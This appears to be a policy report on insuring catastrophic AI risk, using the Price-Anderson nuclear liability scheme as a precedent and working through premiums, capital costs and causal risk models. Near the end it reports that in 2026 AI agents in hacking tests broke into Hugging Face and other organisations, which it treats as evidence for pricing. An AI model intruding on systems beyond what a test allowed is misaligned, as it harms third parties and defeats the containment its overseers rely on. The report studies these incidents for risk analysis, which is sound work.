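Making developers strictly liable for every kind of harm also has a cost. In an abstract published by LexBlog, Mark Geistfeld argues that liability insurance often pays for injuries that victims' own health insurance already covers, and that the public pays for both through higher prices. Strict liability would increase this duplication, and the added expense might exceed the value of the improvement in safety. His objection is strongest for everyday injuries, because in a $100bn accident many victims would have losses that their own insurance did not cover.

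## Nuclear accident insurance under the Price-Anderson Act

Congress opened nuclear power to private companies in 1954. Power companies and equipment makers, including General Electric, told Congress that they would probably stay out unless the law limited their liability for a serious accident. Insurers together would offer at most $60m of cover, and an accident could cost many times that.

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limited the nuclear industry's liability for an accident. *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021), a report prepared for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), describes the original terms. The operator bought $60m of private insurance, the federal government promised up to $500m more, and the industry owed nothing beyond the total of $560m. Congress wanted to guarantee money for victims and to bring private companies into nuclear power. It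 left preventing accidents to the safety regulator.

The government charged for federal cover based on a plant's power, regardless of its safety. The fee was $30 a year per megawatt of heat output, so the operator of a reactor producing 3,000 megawatts of heat paid $90,000 a year for up to $500m of cover.

### How the operators replaced the government

In 1975 Congress began to move the government's share of the risk to the industry. It required the owner of every large reactor to pay a retrospective premium of up to $5m after a serious accident at any other reactor. By November 1982 there were 80 large reactors, so these premiums could raise $400m. Private insurers by then offered $160m, which brought the total to $560m and left the government with nothing to cover at large plants.

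Congress raised the retrospective premium to $63m a reactor in 1988, which took the total above $7bn, and tied later increases to inflation. In 2020 the American scheme could raise $13.4bn from private sources, more than the next ten countries' schemes combined. China, which has the fastest-growing fleet of reactors, required only $48m.

Nearly all of that growth came from the operators. The $60m that insurers offered in 1957 was worth $546m in 2019 prices, but their limit in 2019 was $450m. It rose to $500m at the start of 2024, according to the American Nuclear Society. In real terms, insurers offer less for one plant than they did before they had any experience of the risk, although no accident has ever used up their cover. This is a discouraging precedent for anyone who expects insurers to start with small AI policies and expand them as they learn.

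The insurance has at least been dependable. It stayed available in the mid-1980s, when many American businesses could not buy liability insurance at almost any price. Several insurers left the nuclear pool after the attacks of September 2001 because they feared terrorism at a plant, but the pool still raised its coverage limit by half in 2003.

### Who pays after an accident today

The sums below come from the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* and the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025). They apply to reactors that can generate at least 100 megawatts of electricity.

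| Source of money | Who pays | Most it can provide |
|---|---|---|
| The operator's liability policy | A pool of private insurers | $500m for each site |
| Retrospective premiums | The owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme | About $158m a reactor, or $15bn |
| A 5% surcharge on those premiums | The same owners | About $7.9m a reactor, or $750m |
| Further compensation | Whoever Congress chooses | No fixed amount |

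If a reactor caused $5bn of harm to the public, the operator's insurers would pay the first $500m. The owners of the 95 reactors in the pool would share the remaining $4.5bn equally, at about $47m a reactor. (The 95 include San Onofre Unit 1 in California, which no longer operates.) The law limits each reactor's payments to $24.7m a year, so the owners would take two years to pay.

If the harm were $30bn, the industry would pay about $16.3bn and owe nothing more. The owners would need almost seven years to pay their full share, because together they owe at most about $2.3bn a year. This annual limit protects the pool as well as the owners. Arceneaux and colleagues calculated that companies could afford between $20m and $50m a year for each reactor, and that above $50m small companies and those with several reactors might be unable to pay. Even with the limit, the pool depends on owners paying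 after an accident, and an accident that led regulators to shut similar reactors would cut their income just as the bills arrived.

Congress would decide whether to cover the remaining $13.7bn. The president would have to send it a plan for "full and prompt compensation", but Congress could approve less, and the act does not specify where the money would come from. Victims could receive no more than 15% of the money the industry had paid until a court approved a plan for dividing it. This limit leaves money for later victims, including people whose cancers appear decades after the accident.

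Victims of a nuclear accident would have few sources of compensation outside the Price-Anderson Act, since American property and liability policies exclude nuclear accidents. If Congress created a separate scheme for AI catastrophes, ordinary insurers might likewise remove AI damage from home and business policies. People with good insurance of their own could then be worse off after a disaster whose damage exceeded the scheme's cap.

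The cap applies to each accident, and one disaster can involve several reactors. Three reactors released radioactive material in the 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan. The Congressional Research Service puts the American limit for a similar disaster at $47.8bn, which would mean a bill of almost $500m for every reactor in the pool.

### One operator answers for everyone

The Price-Anderson Act channels the duty to pay for a nuclear accident to the plant's operator, so victims can bring their claims to one company. Under ordinary law, if a faulty valve caused a meltdown, victims might have to work out whether to blame the valve's maker, the engineers who chose it or the operator. The operator's insurance policy also covers anyone else who might be legally liable, including designers, suppliers and maintenance firms.

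Channelling makes it easier for insurers to offer a large amount of cover. An insurer that had separately covered the operator and 20 of its suppliers might face 21 claims from one accident, and would hold money in reserve for them. With a single policy for the site, it knows the most it can lose. The drawback is that the maker of a faulty valve pays the victims nothing, so the operator has to insist on good valves through its contracts and inspections. An AI developer that was liable for every use of its model would find this kind of oversight harder, because it often cannot see what its business customers have built.

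In most accidents, the operator can use the defences that state law allows. It loses most of them if the NRC declares an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", meaning that a substantial amount of radiation left the site and has caused, or probably will cause, substantial harm. The operator then cannot argue that it was careful or that the victim was partly at fault, and charities and government bodies cannot claim immunity. Victims have three years to sue after they learn, or should have learned, of both the injury and its cause.

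Claimants must still prove that radiation from the accident caused the injury. For many cancers this is the hardest part of the case, since a tumour caused by radiation usually looks like any other.

The NRC decided that even the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island was not an extraordinary occurrence. Declaring an extraordinary occurrence matters less than it once did, because almost every state now applies strict liability to nuclear accidents. A new AI law would do better to apply strict liability automatically above a stated level of harm, so that victims and insurers would know the rule in advance instead of waiting for an official to classify the disaster.

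### Renewed until 2065

In 2024, Congress extended the act by 40 years, to the end of 2065. Morgan Lewis' *Congress Gives 40-Year Extension for Price-Anderson Nuclear Liability Framework* (2024) notes that little else in the act changed. Reactors already in the scheme keep their protection for as long as they operate, so the expiry date matters mainly to companies planning new ones.

The NRC had recommended renewing the act for only ten years instead of the usual 20, mainly because companies were starting to build new kinds of reactor, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Concludes No Major Congressional Changes Necessary to Price-Anderson Act* (2021). Earlier expiry dates were useful because Congress changed the act when it renewed it. It created the retrospective premiums in 1975 and greatly increased them in 1988. Congress can still amend the act at any time, but it won't have to renew it for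 four decades. Even ten years would be a long time to leave a liability cap for AI unchanged.

The Act's weaker requirements for small reactors give developers a reason to divide a plant into smaller units. The owner of a reactor below 100 megawatts pays no retrospective premiums, and total liability for an accident there is still the $560m that Congress set in 1957. NuScale has designed a plant with up to six 77-megawatt reactors, or 462 megawatts in total. Its owner would need at most $74m of insurance, and the government would cover the other $486m. A plant with six 120-megawatt reactors would count as one large reactor, and its owner would owe up to $165.9m after an accident elsewhere. A computing threshold in AI insurance rules would give developers a similar reason to divide their work, and computing work is easier to divide than a power station.

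### The insurers and the operators' institute

American Nuclear Insurers (ANI), an association of insurance companies, provides the $500m liability policies. Each member takes a fixed share of every policy. In 2019, ANI's 23 members kept 66% of the risk, passed 27% to an insurer owned by the power companies, and passed the rest to reinsurers around the world, including nuclear pools in other countries. Spreading the risk this widely lets insurers cover a plant that none of them would cover alone.

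After inspecting a plant, ANI's engineers send the operator recommendations. These engineers can have long experience; for example, ANI's director of specialty risk engineering had worked there for 15 years in engineering and fire protection when the broker WTW interviewed him for *Evaluating risk for advanced nuclear* (2026). ANI also rates how well each plant is engineered and run, and adjusts the plant's premium to match.

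The premium is too small to influence an operator much. A site with one reactor paid about $1.1m on average in 2025. A 1,000-megawatt reactor that sells electricity at $40 a megawatt-hour earns $960,000 a day, so two days out of service cost it more than a year of liability insurance. An operator that follows ANI's advice probably does so to keep the plant running, or to stay on good terms with the only insurer that sells the policy, rather than to get a discount.

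Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), the mutual that takes the 27% share, mainly insures the plants themselves. The NRC requires each reactor site to have at least $1.06bn of insurance to pay for making the reactor safe and decontaminating the site after an accident, and NEIL is the only company that provides it.

NEIL's members must also belong to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the industry founded in 1979 after Three Mile Island. INPO inspects plants and shares the best practices it finds. Membership is nominally voluntary, but an operator that left would risk losing its NEIL policy, and without that policy it would breach the NRC's rules.

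INPO usually keeps its criticism private, but it has publicized criticism within the industry to put pressure on companies. Trout cites a case from Joseph Rees's history of the institute, *Hostages of Each Other*, in which a power company ignored INPO's warnings. INPO took the warnings to the company's board and to the NRC, and the company's chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs. The plant was Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, which the NRC had already ordered to shut in 1987 because operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO could force the managers out partly because the board could not reopen the plant without satisfying the NRC.

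### What the insurers paid after Three Mile Island

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down. When Pennsylvania's governor advised pregnant women and families with young children to leave, the insurers already had money available. Adjusters advanced living expenses to evacuated families and asked them to return what they did not use. Families sent back several thousand dollars. The insurers also replaced lost wages for more than 600 people and families.

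The remaining claims took much longer. The insurers settled a class action by residents who had lost money, but the last lawsuit did not end until 2003. The insurers paid about $71m in total, including $42m in compensation and $29m in legal and other expenses. This was less than the $140m that the operator's policy then provided, so the other reactor owners paid nothing. It was unclear whether the act covered an evacuation ordered as a precaution until Congress settled the point in 1988. An AI law would need a similar provision, for example to cover a hospital that disconnects its computers after a warning that a model has escaped.

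Cleaning up the reactor cost $973m, almost 14 times as much as the claims and lawsuits. The NRC began requiring on-site insurance afterwards because it feared that an operator might not be able to afford such a clean-up.

Three Mile Island is good evidence that the insurers could pay ordinary claims quickly, but poor evidence of how they would cope with a catastrophe, because the accident had no detectable effect on anyone's health. No accident has ever required the retrospective premiums, which make up more than nine-tenths of the money in the scheme.

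### Did the scheme make reactors safer?

Trout calls the nuclear scheme a successful precedent and has modelled an AI proposal on it. *Insurance and the public–private management of risk at US commercial nuclear power* (Gudgel, 2023) traces the scheme's effect on safety through the act's passage and renewals.

On paper, the scheme gives an operator very little reason to prevent harm to the public. Suppose a reactor has a one in 10,000 chance each year of an accident that uses up the whole $16.3bn, and a precaution would halve that chance. The precaution would save about $815,000 a year in expected claims, divided as follows:

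| Who saves | Expected saving a year |
|---|---|
| The owner of the reactor | $8,300 |
| The owners of the other 94 reactors | $780,000 |
| The insurers of the site | $25,000 |

The owner that takes the precaution receives about 1% of the benefit, because after an accident it would owe the same retrospective premium as everyone else. Its insurers do not gain much either. Nearly all of the benefit goes to other reactor owners, which explains why they were willing to pay for an institute that inspects their neighbours. (The owner would also lose its reactor in an accident, and NEIL's policy may not make up for all of that loss.)

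The history fits this account fairly well. The Three Mile Island accident happened even though insurers had covered reactors for more than 20 years and retrospective premiums had been law for more than three. The industry founded INPO only after the accident, when it had seen how much one company's failure could damage public trust in the others and subject them to new regulation. Trout reports that commentators have generally found INPO very effective.

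The insurers' effect on plant safety is much harder to measure. The NRC reviews each reactor's design before licensing it, keeps its own inspectors at every operating plant and can order a plant to close. It tightened its rules after Three Mile Island and again after Fukushima. An improvement in safety since 1979 could have come from this regulation, or from owners discovering that a well-run plant earns more. The study of Michigan's fuel tanks compared the state with neighbours that had kept a flat price for cover. Researchers can't make a similar comparison for large American reactors, because all of them have had the same kind of insurance and the same regulator.

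The small number of accidents doesn't settle the question either. Arceneaux and colleagues estimate about a 5% chance of reactor core damage over ten years, apparently for all American reactors together. Even if the risk were twice as high, a decade without an accident would be likely.

Insurance probably helped mainly by giving INPO leverage over its members. Premiums probably had little effect, and nobody has shown what either the leverage or the premiums would have achieved without the NRC.

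### How large is the subsidy?

Critics say that the cap subsidises nuclear power because operators do not pay for the worst accidents they could cause. Supporters reply that it has cost taxpayers almost nothing and gives victims a more certain source of money than a lawsuit would. The cap can be a subsidy even if it has cost taxpayers little, because a promise to cover a rare loss requires no payment in most years.

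In 1990 Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell estimated the subsidy at about $22m per reactor per year. Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes corrected their calculation in 1998 and arrived at about $2.3m. In 2008 the Congressional Budget Office estimated it at about $600,000.

Such estimates differ so much because they depend on accidents that have never happened. For a single type of accident, the calculation is

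*yearly subsidy = probability of the accident × (harm − cap)*.

Plant owners have modelled the harm that their worst accidents would do outside the site. Their answers ranged from $6bn to $57bn. Fukushima did more than $90bn of damage to the public, according to media reports that the Congressional Research Service cites. With a cap of $16.3bn, the subsidy for one reactor would be:

| Harm from the accident | If its yearly chance is 1 in 100,000 | If its yearly chance is 1 in 1,000,000 |
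|---|---|---|
| $6bn | Nothing | Nothing |
| $57bn | About $407,000 | About $41,000 |
| $90bn | $737,000 | About $74,000 |

The estimate also depends on which costs it includes. Arceneaux and colleagues put Fukushima's total damage at more than $200bn, over twice the figure for harm to the public.

A deeper disagreement is about what would happen without the act. If operators would otherwise have to insure against the whole loss, the cap saves them a great deal of money. But in practice an operator with $5bn in assets would go bankrupt long before it had paid for a very large accident, whereas the present scheme can provide $16.3bn. Compared with bankruptcy, the act makes the industry as a whole pay more.

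This is a good reply to critics who look only at who pays. It is weaker on incentives, because other companies supply the extra money and the operator that caused the accident pays only its small share. The act also helped companies build reactors they would not otherwise have built, and the public bears whatever risk those reactors add above the cap. A liability cap for AI would have the same effect if it led a developer to release a system it would otherwise have thought too risky.

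### What carries over to AI

Frontier AI, like nuclear power, has few operators, and their reputations depend on one another. A serious accident at one AI developer would probably bring lawsuits, new rules and public anger for all of them, as Three Mile Island did for power companies. Developers therefore have a reason to inspect each other, and the industry is small enough for a single institute to know every member well. Trout thinks the peer pressure, fragile public trust and constant threat of regulation that made INPO work could make a similar institute work for AI.

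Competition between AI developers would make this harder. Most of the power companies that founded INPO sold electricity in their own territories, so they lost nothing by helping a distant company run its reactor better. AI developers compete for the same customers and staff, and the technical details of their models are often the secrets they most want to protect. An AI institute might partly avoid this problem by sharing reports of failures and near misses without those details.

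Engineers also understand how a reactor fails. A core that loses its cooling will overheat and melt, and engineers can calculate how much radioactive material it holds and where the wind would carry it. Their estimates still differ by a factor of nine, as the plant owners' figures show. Nobody has an equivalent description of how an AI system would cause a catastrophe.

A reactor also stays in one place, so inspectors can visit it, the authorities can evacuate the area around it, and investigators can trace a release of radiation back to it. An AI developer can run thousands of copies of a model at once in several countries, and anyone who steals the weights can run more. ANI can limit its loss to $500m for each site, but an AI insurer would first have to decide what counts as a site or as one accident.

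The largest difference is that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses reactors, while no American agency licenses frontier AI models. Insurers never had to decide whether a reactor was safe enough to operate, because the NRC did so before they wrote the policy and kept inspecting the plant afterwards. An AI version of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) could warn a developer's board, but if the board ignored the warnings, no regulator would have the power to keep the system switched off.

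## Whether AI catastrophe can be priced

Without a licensing agency to rely on, an insurer covering frontier AI would have to judge the danger itself and turn that judgement into a yearly premium. The premium has four parts:

*premium = probability × insured loss + capital cost + expenses + uncertainty charge*.

The first part, the expected loss, is what the insurer would pay out in an average year. It includes only damages that the developer legally owes, up to the policy limit. The capital cost is the return that investors require for keeping money available to pay a large claim. Expenses include inspections and legal fees, and the uncertainty charge protects the insurer if its estimates are too low.

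### The premium for a $2bn policy

Suppose a developer buys a policy with a $2bn limit and has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of an accident that uses up the whole sum. The expected loss is $2m a year. But the insurer must be able to pay $2bn at any time, so it keeps that much in safe investments. Assume its investors require 10% a year on top of what those investments earn. The capital then costs $200m a year, and a different rate would change that cost in proportion. The annual premium is therefore $202m before expenses and any charge for uncertainty.

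If the developer halves the risk to 1 in 2,000, the expected loss falls to $1m. But the insurer still needs $2bn in reserve, so the premium falls only to $201m, a discount of half of one per cent.

That $1m fairly reflects the claims the insurer avoids, but it can be far less than the benefit to everyone else. If the accident would do $100bn of damage, halving its chance is worth $50m a year to society. A $10m precaution that achieved this would be well worth the money, but a $1m saving on the premium would give the developer too little reason to pay for it.

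The capital cost also discourages useful systems. A system with a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of doing $100bn of damage causes $100m a year in expected harm. If it earns $150m a year, it is worth running, but its owner cannot afford a $202m premium.

The earlier examples of full insurance left this cost out. Adding it at the same rate to $100bn of cover would raise the premium from $1bn a year to $11bn. The $300m precaution would still save $500m in premium, so a developer would still have an incentive to take it, but a developer with $10bn in assets could not pay the premium.

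### Sharing capital and refusing cover

An insurer can back several policies with the same capital if they are unlikely to pay out together. Suppose it insures the developer and also covers 19 unrelated risks, such as an earthquake in Japan and a dam failure in Brazil, each with a $2bn limit and a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of a total loss. With $4bn of capital it could pay two total losses in the same year, and the chance of three is about one in a million. The capital costs $400m a year, or $20m a policy, so the developer's premium falls from $202m to $22m. Halving the developer's risk still saves $1m, but that is now nearly 5% of the premium.

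This saving would disappear if the other 19 policies also covered AI developers and one flaw could trigger all 20. The insurer would then need $40bn of capital, and each developer's share of the cost of that capital would return to $200m.

Discounts can be substantial where insurers share capital widely. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, report that nuclear insurers vary their premiums by up to about 40% according to engineers' findings, and that cyber insurers offer discounts of up to 25% for excellent security. (Many of the report's contributors work for insurers or brokers.)

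An insurer can also make a precaution a condition of cover. Suppose the law requires the $2bn policy and the developer earns $500m a year before paying the premium. Losing the policy would cost the developer the $298m it keeps after the premium, so it would spend $10m on a precaution if the insurer demanded it. The risk of being refused cover is therefore a much stronger incentive than the $1m discount.

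But the insurer also saves only $1m a year in expected claims. If checking the precaution costs $3m in engineers' time, an insurer concerned only with average losses would skip the check. It might check anyway because a $2bn claim could ruin it, and Trout notes that insurance regulators step in as an insurer's capital falls.

### Why a quoted price is not a probability

People in the insurance industry told Trout that a few large specialist insurers might cover catastrophic AI risks for about 6% to 10% of the policy limit, if the required cover was no more than a few hundred million dollars. Cyber insurance typically costs 0.05% to 0.5% of the limit, and the average nuclear liability premium for a single-reactor site is about 0.2%.

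It would be easy to read 8% as an estimate that AI will cause a disaster about once every 12 years. But a price of $24m for a $300m policy is compatible with very different beliefs about the danger:

| Capital cost | Expenses | What remains for expected loss | Yearly chance of a total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing | $24m | 1 in 12.5 |
| $15m | $3m | $6m | 1 in 50 |
| $20m | $3.7m | $0.3m | 1 in 1,000 |

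Any charge for uncertainty would lower the implied chance further. At the 10% rate used above, $300m of capital would cost $30m, so an insurer that quoted $24m would have to share its capital with other policies or accept a lower return. Smaller claims also complicate the calculation, because ten $30m claims cost the insurer as much as one total loss.

Insurers' charge for uncertainty may make up much of the premium. Rosanes (2026), in *Insurers cannot price what they cannot evaluate, Gallagher Re warns*, reports a broker's complaint that the usual tests of AI models were not designed for insurance. Reinsurers, which insure insurers, therefore charge for their uncertainty about a model instead of its actual risk. Better tests could lower the premium without making the model safer.

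Lack of access to models is a bigger obstacle than the cost of testing, because independent testers cannot examine a model that its developer keeps to itself. Running one well-known set of tests on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 cost just under $5,000, according to Risk & Insurance's *Restricted AI Models and Opaque Benchmarks Threaten the Emerging AI Insurance Market*.

### Claims records and causal models

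An insurer can use its claims records to estimate the expected loss from common accidents, such as Michigan's fuel-tank leaks, without knowing exactly how steel rusts.

AI insurers have few claims to count, so some use simulated tests instead. Trout and colleagues propose multiplying a system's failure rate in tests by the average cost of a failure and by how much the customer uses the system. Suppose a company's chatbot gives seriously harmful financial advice once in every million conversations, at an average cost of $50,000. If it holds ten million conversations a year, the expected annual loss is $500,000. Such tests measure the current system, whereas claims records describe systems the company may have already replaced.

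This method cannot measure the risk of rare catastrophes. If a model holds a billion conversations a year and has a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of causing a disaster, the chance in any one conversation is about one in a trillion, which is too small for anyone to run enough tests to observe.

An insurer can instead build a causal model, which breaks a disaster into steps and estimates each one. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, did this for nine kinds of cyberattack. In each model, the expected damage in a year is

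*attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success*.

The researchers first estimated these numbers for attackers who made little or no use of AI. They split each attack into stages, such as getting into a network and running malicious software there. Then they asked how the numbers would change if the attackers had a model that could solve hacking problems of a given difficulty. For one kind of attack, nine cybersecurity experts gave estimates, discussed their disagreements and estimated again. For the rest, the researchers used language models in place of experts. They then used a computer to draw thousands of combinations from the estimates and produce a range of possible losses.

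In seven of the nine models, the AI available at the time increased the expected damage. But the experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about the chance of success. They also disagreed more as the hacking problems got harder. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers to make decisions.

Multiplying estimates together makes such disagreements larger. Suppose 100 groups each attempt five attacks a year, 2% of the attempts succeed and each success does $20m of damage. The expected damage is $200m a year. If the number of groups, the number of attempts and the damage per success could each be three times higher or lower, the expected damage could be anywhere from about $7m to $5.4bn. The extremes are unlikely if the errors are independent, but more likely if an expert who underestimates one number tends to underestimate the others.

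An insurer would need to know more than the expected damage. It would also need to know how likely a $2bn loss is in a single year, and how much of the damage a court would make the AI developer pay for. For now, the model is mainly useful for showing which estimates matter most and where experts should look for evidence. Commercial firms have begun similar work. *AI Catastrophe Risk*, by Laux, Anderson and Tenenbaum for CyberCube, which sells risk models to insurers, sets out six families of AI disaster.

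### Four dangers that insurers have priced

Trout looks for evidence in four other risks for which insurers had little experience of the worst case. The table gives his figures, except for the payments after Three Mile Island and the pandemic's health losses. The figures for health losses come from Trout and colleagues.

| Danger | Size of losses | How insurers fared |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | $60m (WannaCry) and $3bn (NotPetya) in insured losses in 2017; $400m to $1.5bn from the 2024 CrowdStrike outage | Cyber insurance has been profitable overall; prices rose little after these events, but sharply when claims surged in 2020 and 2021 |
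| Pandemics | More than $10tn in health losses from Covid-19 in the United States | Life insurers coped well; insurers of business interruption lost heavily |
| Nuclear accidents | About $71m paid after Three Mile Island | Nuclear insurance has been profitable |
| Terrorism | $32.5bn in insured losses from the attacks of September 2001, out of about $80bn in damage | Insurers had charged nothing extra for the risk, then withdrew cover or raised prices sharply |

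Trout concludes that insurers do fairly well with dangers they recognise, even when the probability is uncertain, but fail with dangers they never considered. Life insurers had modelled pandemics and held capital for them. Business insurers had not foreseen long lockdowns, and cyber insurers had not foreseen how criminals would exploit the pandemic, which he blames for the surge in cyber claims. After the 2001 attacks, the price per dollar of cover at Chicago's O'Hare airport rose more than 275-fold.

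The nuclear case is the most striking, because it lets us compare insurers' estimates with those of a causal model. Trout reports that Chernick, Fairley and colleagues inferred from premiums that insurers expected serious core damage about once in 400 years of running a reactor. Their analysis appeared in *Design, Costs, and Acceptability of an Electric Utility Self-Insurance Pool*, a 1981 report for the NRC. The Rasmussen Report, a government study that traced how failures inside a reactor could combine, had put the figure at once in 20,000 years. A 1992 NRC study of events at real plants found the insurers' figure closer to the truth.

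This shows that a detailed causal model can be badly wrong, here by a factor of up to 50, even for a machine that engineers understood. It is weaker evidence that the insurers were good at estimating. Premiums include capital costs and a charge for uncertainty, so the frequency they imply may be higher than the one the insurers believed. If two-thirds of the premium covered these other things, an implied frequency of 1 in 400 would mean the insurers believed it was 1 in 1,200. Insurers that charge heavily for uncertainty will appear to have estimated well whenever the experts were too optimistic.

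There is better evidence that nuclear insurers can tell safer plants from riskier ones. Trout reports that the insurers' engineering ratings agree with the NRC's findings and with a safety index that the plant operators' institute usually keeps private.

The cyber record is less reassuring than the table suggests. In 2017 American cyber insurers paid out only 32% of their premiums in claims, despite the NotPetya cyberattack. But one of the largest NotPetya claims, about $1.4bn from the drug company Merck, fell on property policies whose premiums did not account for cyberattacks. Cyber insurers have also kept their losses down by excluding many catastrophes from coverage. And they have yet to face a 1-in-250-year cyber disaster in the United States, for which a 2023 estimate put insured losses at $30bn, ten times NotPetya's.

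Trout's distinction between recognised and unrecognised dangers is also easier to draw in hindsight than in advance. American insurers knew about terrorism before 2001, and earlier attacks had cost hundreds of millions of dollars, but they had missed how large an attack could be. An insurer can also be ruined by a danger it recognises, through a policy nobody connected with that danger. Many business insurers had thought about pandemics, and believed their policies excluded them until courts ruled otherwise.

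AI catastrophe is now a recognised danger, and insurers can read detailed warnings about engineered diseases, attacks on power grids and systems that escape control. On Trout's account this should help, but an insurer that recognises a danger may refuse to cover it. Before the year 2000, widespread fear of computer failures led insurers to exclude them and to press customers to fix their machines. These measures may have prevented some losses, but they did not establish a price for the risk.

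### What makes AI harder

Most liability policies last a year. Trout and colleagues report that the length of task an AI agent can complete alone is doubling about every four months. If that continues, the agents a policy covers will be able to complete tasks about eight times as long by the end of the year as when the insurer set the price.

A new model can change the risk for companies that do not use it. Mozilla fixed 423 security flaws in its Firefox browser in April 2026 with the help of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, compared with 258 in all of 2025. An attacker with a similar model could find such flaws too, so a cyber policy sold in January might carry a different risk by May. Trout and colleagues want insurers to repeat their tests every few months, which would help if the policy also let insurers change the price or require new precautions.

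Three companies provide the models behind more than 80% of AI deployments, so one model's failure could cause losses for many policyholders at once. Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies with $10m limits, each with a 1% yearly chance of a total loss. If the losses are independent, it can expect about ten claims a year and will rarely see more than 20, so it might hold $200m of capital. But if all the customers rely on one model with a 1% yearly chance of failing everywhere at once, the insurer needs $10bn to cover the claims. The expected loss is $100,000 a policy in both cases, but if capital costs 10% a year, the extra capital raises the premium from $120,000 to $1.1m.

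Many companies reduce this danger by keeping a second provider's model ready as a backup, and developers can reduce it further by repairing flaws quickly. But customers can also have losses at the same time without sharing a model, for instance if one court ruling makes all of them liable for something they thought was lawful. RAND's *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies five ways AI could cause such clusters of losses across different kinds of insurance.

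Experts' estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe can differ by orders of magnitude. Suppose three experts put the yearly chance of a total loss on the $2bn policy at 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000. If the insurer weights them equally, the average is about 1 in 270 and the expected yearly loss is $7.4m, compared with $2m using the middle estimate alone. The most pessimistic estimate accounts for nine-tenths of the $7.4m, so the price depends mostly on whether the insurer includes it.

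**Losses with no stable average.** For many kinds of accident, very large losses are so rare that they hardly affect the average, but in a heavy-tailed distribution they can dominate it. Suppose AI accidents that cost $1bn happen once in 100 years, and that each tenfold increase in size makes an accident ten times rarer. A $10bn accident then happens once in 1,000 years and a $100bn accident once in 10,000. Each size adds the same $10m a year to the expected loss, so the total depends on the largest accident the insurer includes.

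If each tenfold increase in an accident's size makes it only five times rarer, $1bn accidents add $10m a year to the expected loss, $10bn accidents add $20m, $100bn accidents add $40m and $1tn accidents add $80m. Past losses are then a poor guide, because the average jumps with each new record. Adding customers may not help either. Trout and colleagues point out that when a single loss can exceed everything else the insurer covers, each new policy can add more risk than its premium covers.

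A policy limit solves much of this problem for the insurer. If the limit is $2bn, the insurer pays the same for a $1tn accident as for a $2bn one, so it needs to estimate only how often losses will reach the limit. Somebody else still bears the losses above the limit, and a government that promised to cover them would have no cap on what it might pay.

### What the agent intrusions of 2026 add

An insurer would learn little from many years without a catastrophe. Suppose it thinks the yearly chance of a total loss is equally likely to be 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000. The expected loss on the $2bn policy is then $10.1m a year. After ten years without an accident, the insurer should still give the higher figure a 48% chance, and the expected loss falls only to about $9.6m a year.

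Near misses happen more often than catastrophes, so they can provide more evidence. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) recommends Bayesian methods, which start from an expert's belief and revise it as evidence arrives. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, which evaluates AI systems, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. Anthropic disclosed the same month that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests. According to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, incidents including hacking by rogue agents have exposed how little insurance AI companies can buy.

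Suppose the insurer believes that a serious intrusion has an 80% chance of happening within a year if the higher estimate of the danger is correct, but only a 5% chance if the lower one is. After one such intrusion, the insurer should be about 94% confident in the higher estimate, which raises the expected loss from $10.1m to $18.8m, a much larger change than ten quiet years would produce.

The weakness is that the insurer had to invent the 80% and the 5%. Nobody knows how intrusions relate to catastrophes:

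*yearly chance of catastrophe = intrusions a year × chance that one becomes a catastrophe*.

With four intrusions a year, the yearly chance of a catastrophe is 1 in 1,000 if one intrusion in 4,000 turns into a disaster, and 1 in 10 if one in 40 does. The incidents of 2026 give some evidence of how many intrusions to expect, but almost none of how many would become disasters.

Even the number of intrusions is hard to interpret. They happened during tests, some of which asked agents to hack, so they may overstate the danger from ordinary use. Developers may also have missed or concealed other intrusions. To calculate a rate, an insurer would need to know how many agents ran under similar conditions without breaking out. The developers have presumably fixed some of the faults since, so last summer's rate is a poor guide to next summer's.

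CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* proposes a federal database of AI incidents, modelled on one for aviation, to supply the missing data on the frequency and size of losses. For catastrophes, the most useful records would be of near misses, including how each one began and what stopped it. Insurers could then estimate some of the later steps in a causal model instead of guessing them.

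Data on ordinary AI incidents are a poor substitute for data on catastrophes. Using indexes of reported incidents and AI use, Trout and colleagues find that incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% between 2023 and 2025, though they warn that the data are too noisy for strong conclusions. The worst incidents became more serious over a similar period. An early one involved a chatbot that invented an airline's refund policy, and later ones led to lawsuits over deaths. An insurer that extrapolated from the falling rate could cut its premiums just as the chance of a very large claim was growing.

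### Whether a regulator would know better

Trout replies that a government agency would be just as ignorant as insurers. Most of the people who understand frontier models work for the developers, and governments did not foresee the September 11 attacks or the long pandemic lockdowns any better than insurers did. If nobody can estimate the danger, that is a problem for every AI policy, not just insurance.

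The reply is fair, but an agency can regulate usefully with less knowledge than an insurer needs. To set a premium, an insurer has to estimate the probability of a loss and its size in dollars. An agency that requires developers to guard their model weights needs to know only that theft is dangerous and that the precaution is worth its cost, which may be clear even if estimates of the danger differ a hundredfold. An insurer could impose the same condition, but it would still have to set a price or decline the business. If the law required cover and every insurer declined because none could price the risk, the developer would have to stop altogether.

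Governments may also know things that insurers don't. Some test frontier models for their ability to help with weapons or cyberattacks, using secret information that no private company could obtain. Trout and colleagues suggest that these governments share summary scores with insurers. An insurer could use the scores to tell which of two models was more dangerous and charge its developer more, even though the scores would not give the probability of a disaster.

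## How much AI risk insurers and investors will carry

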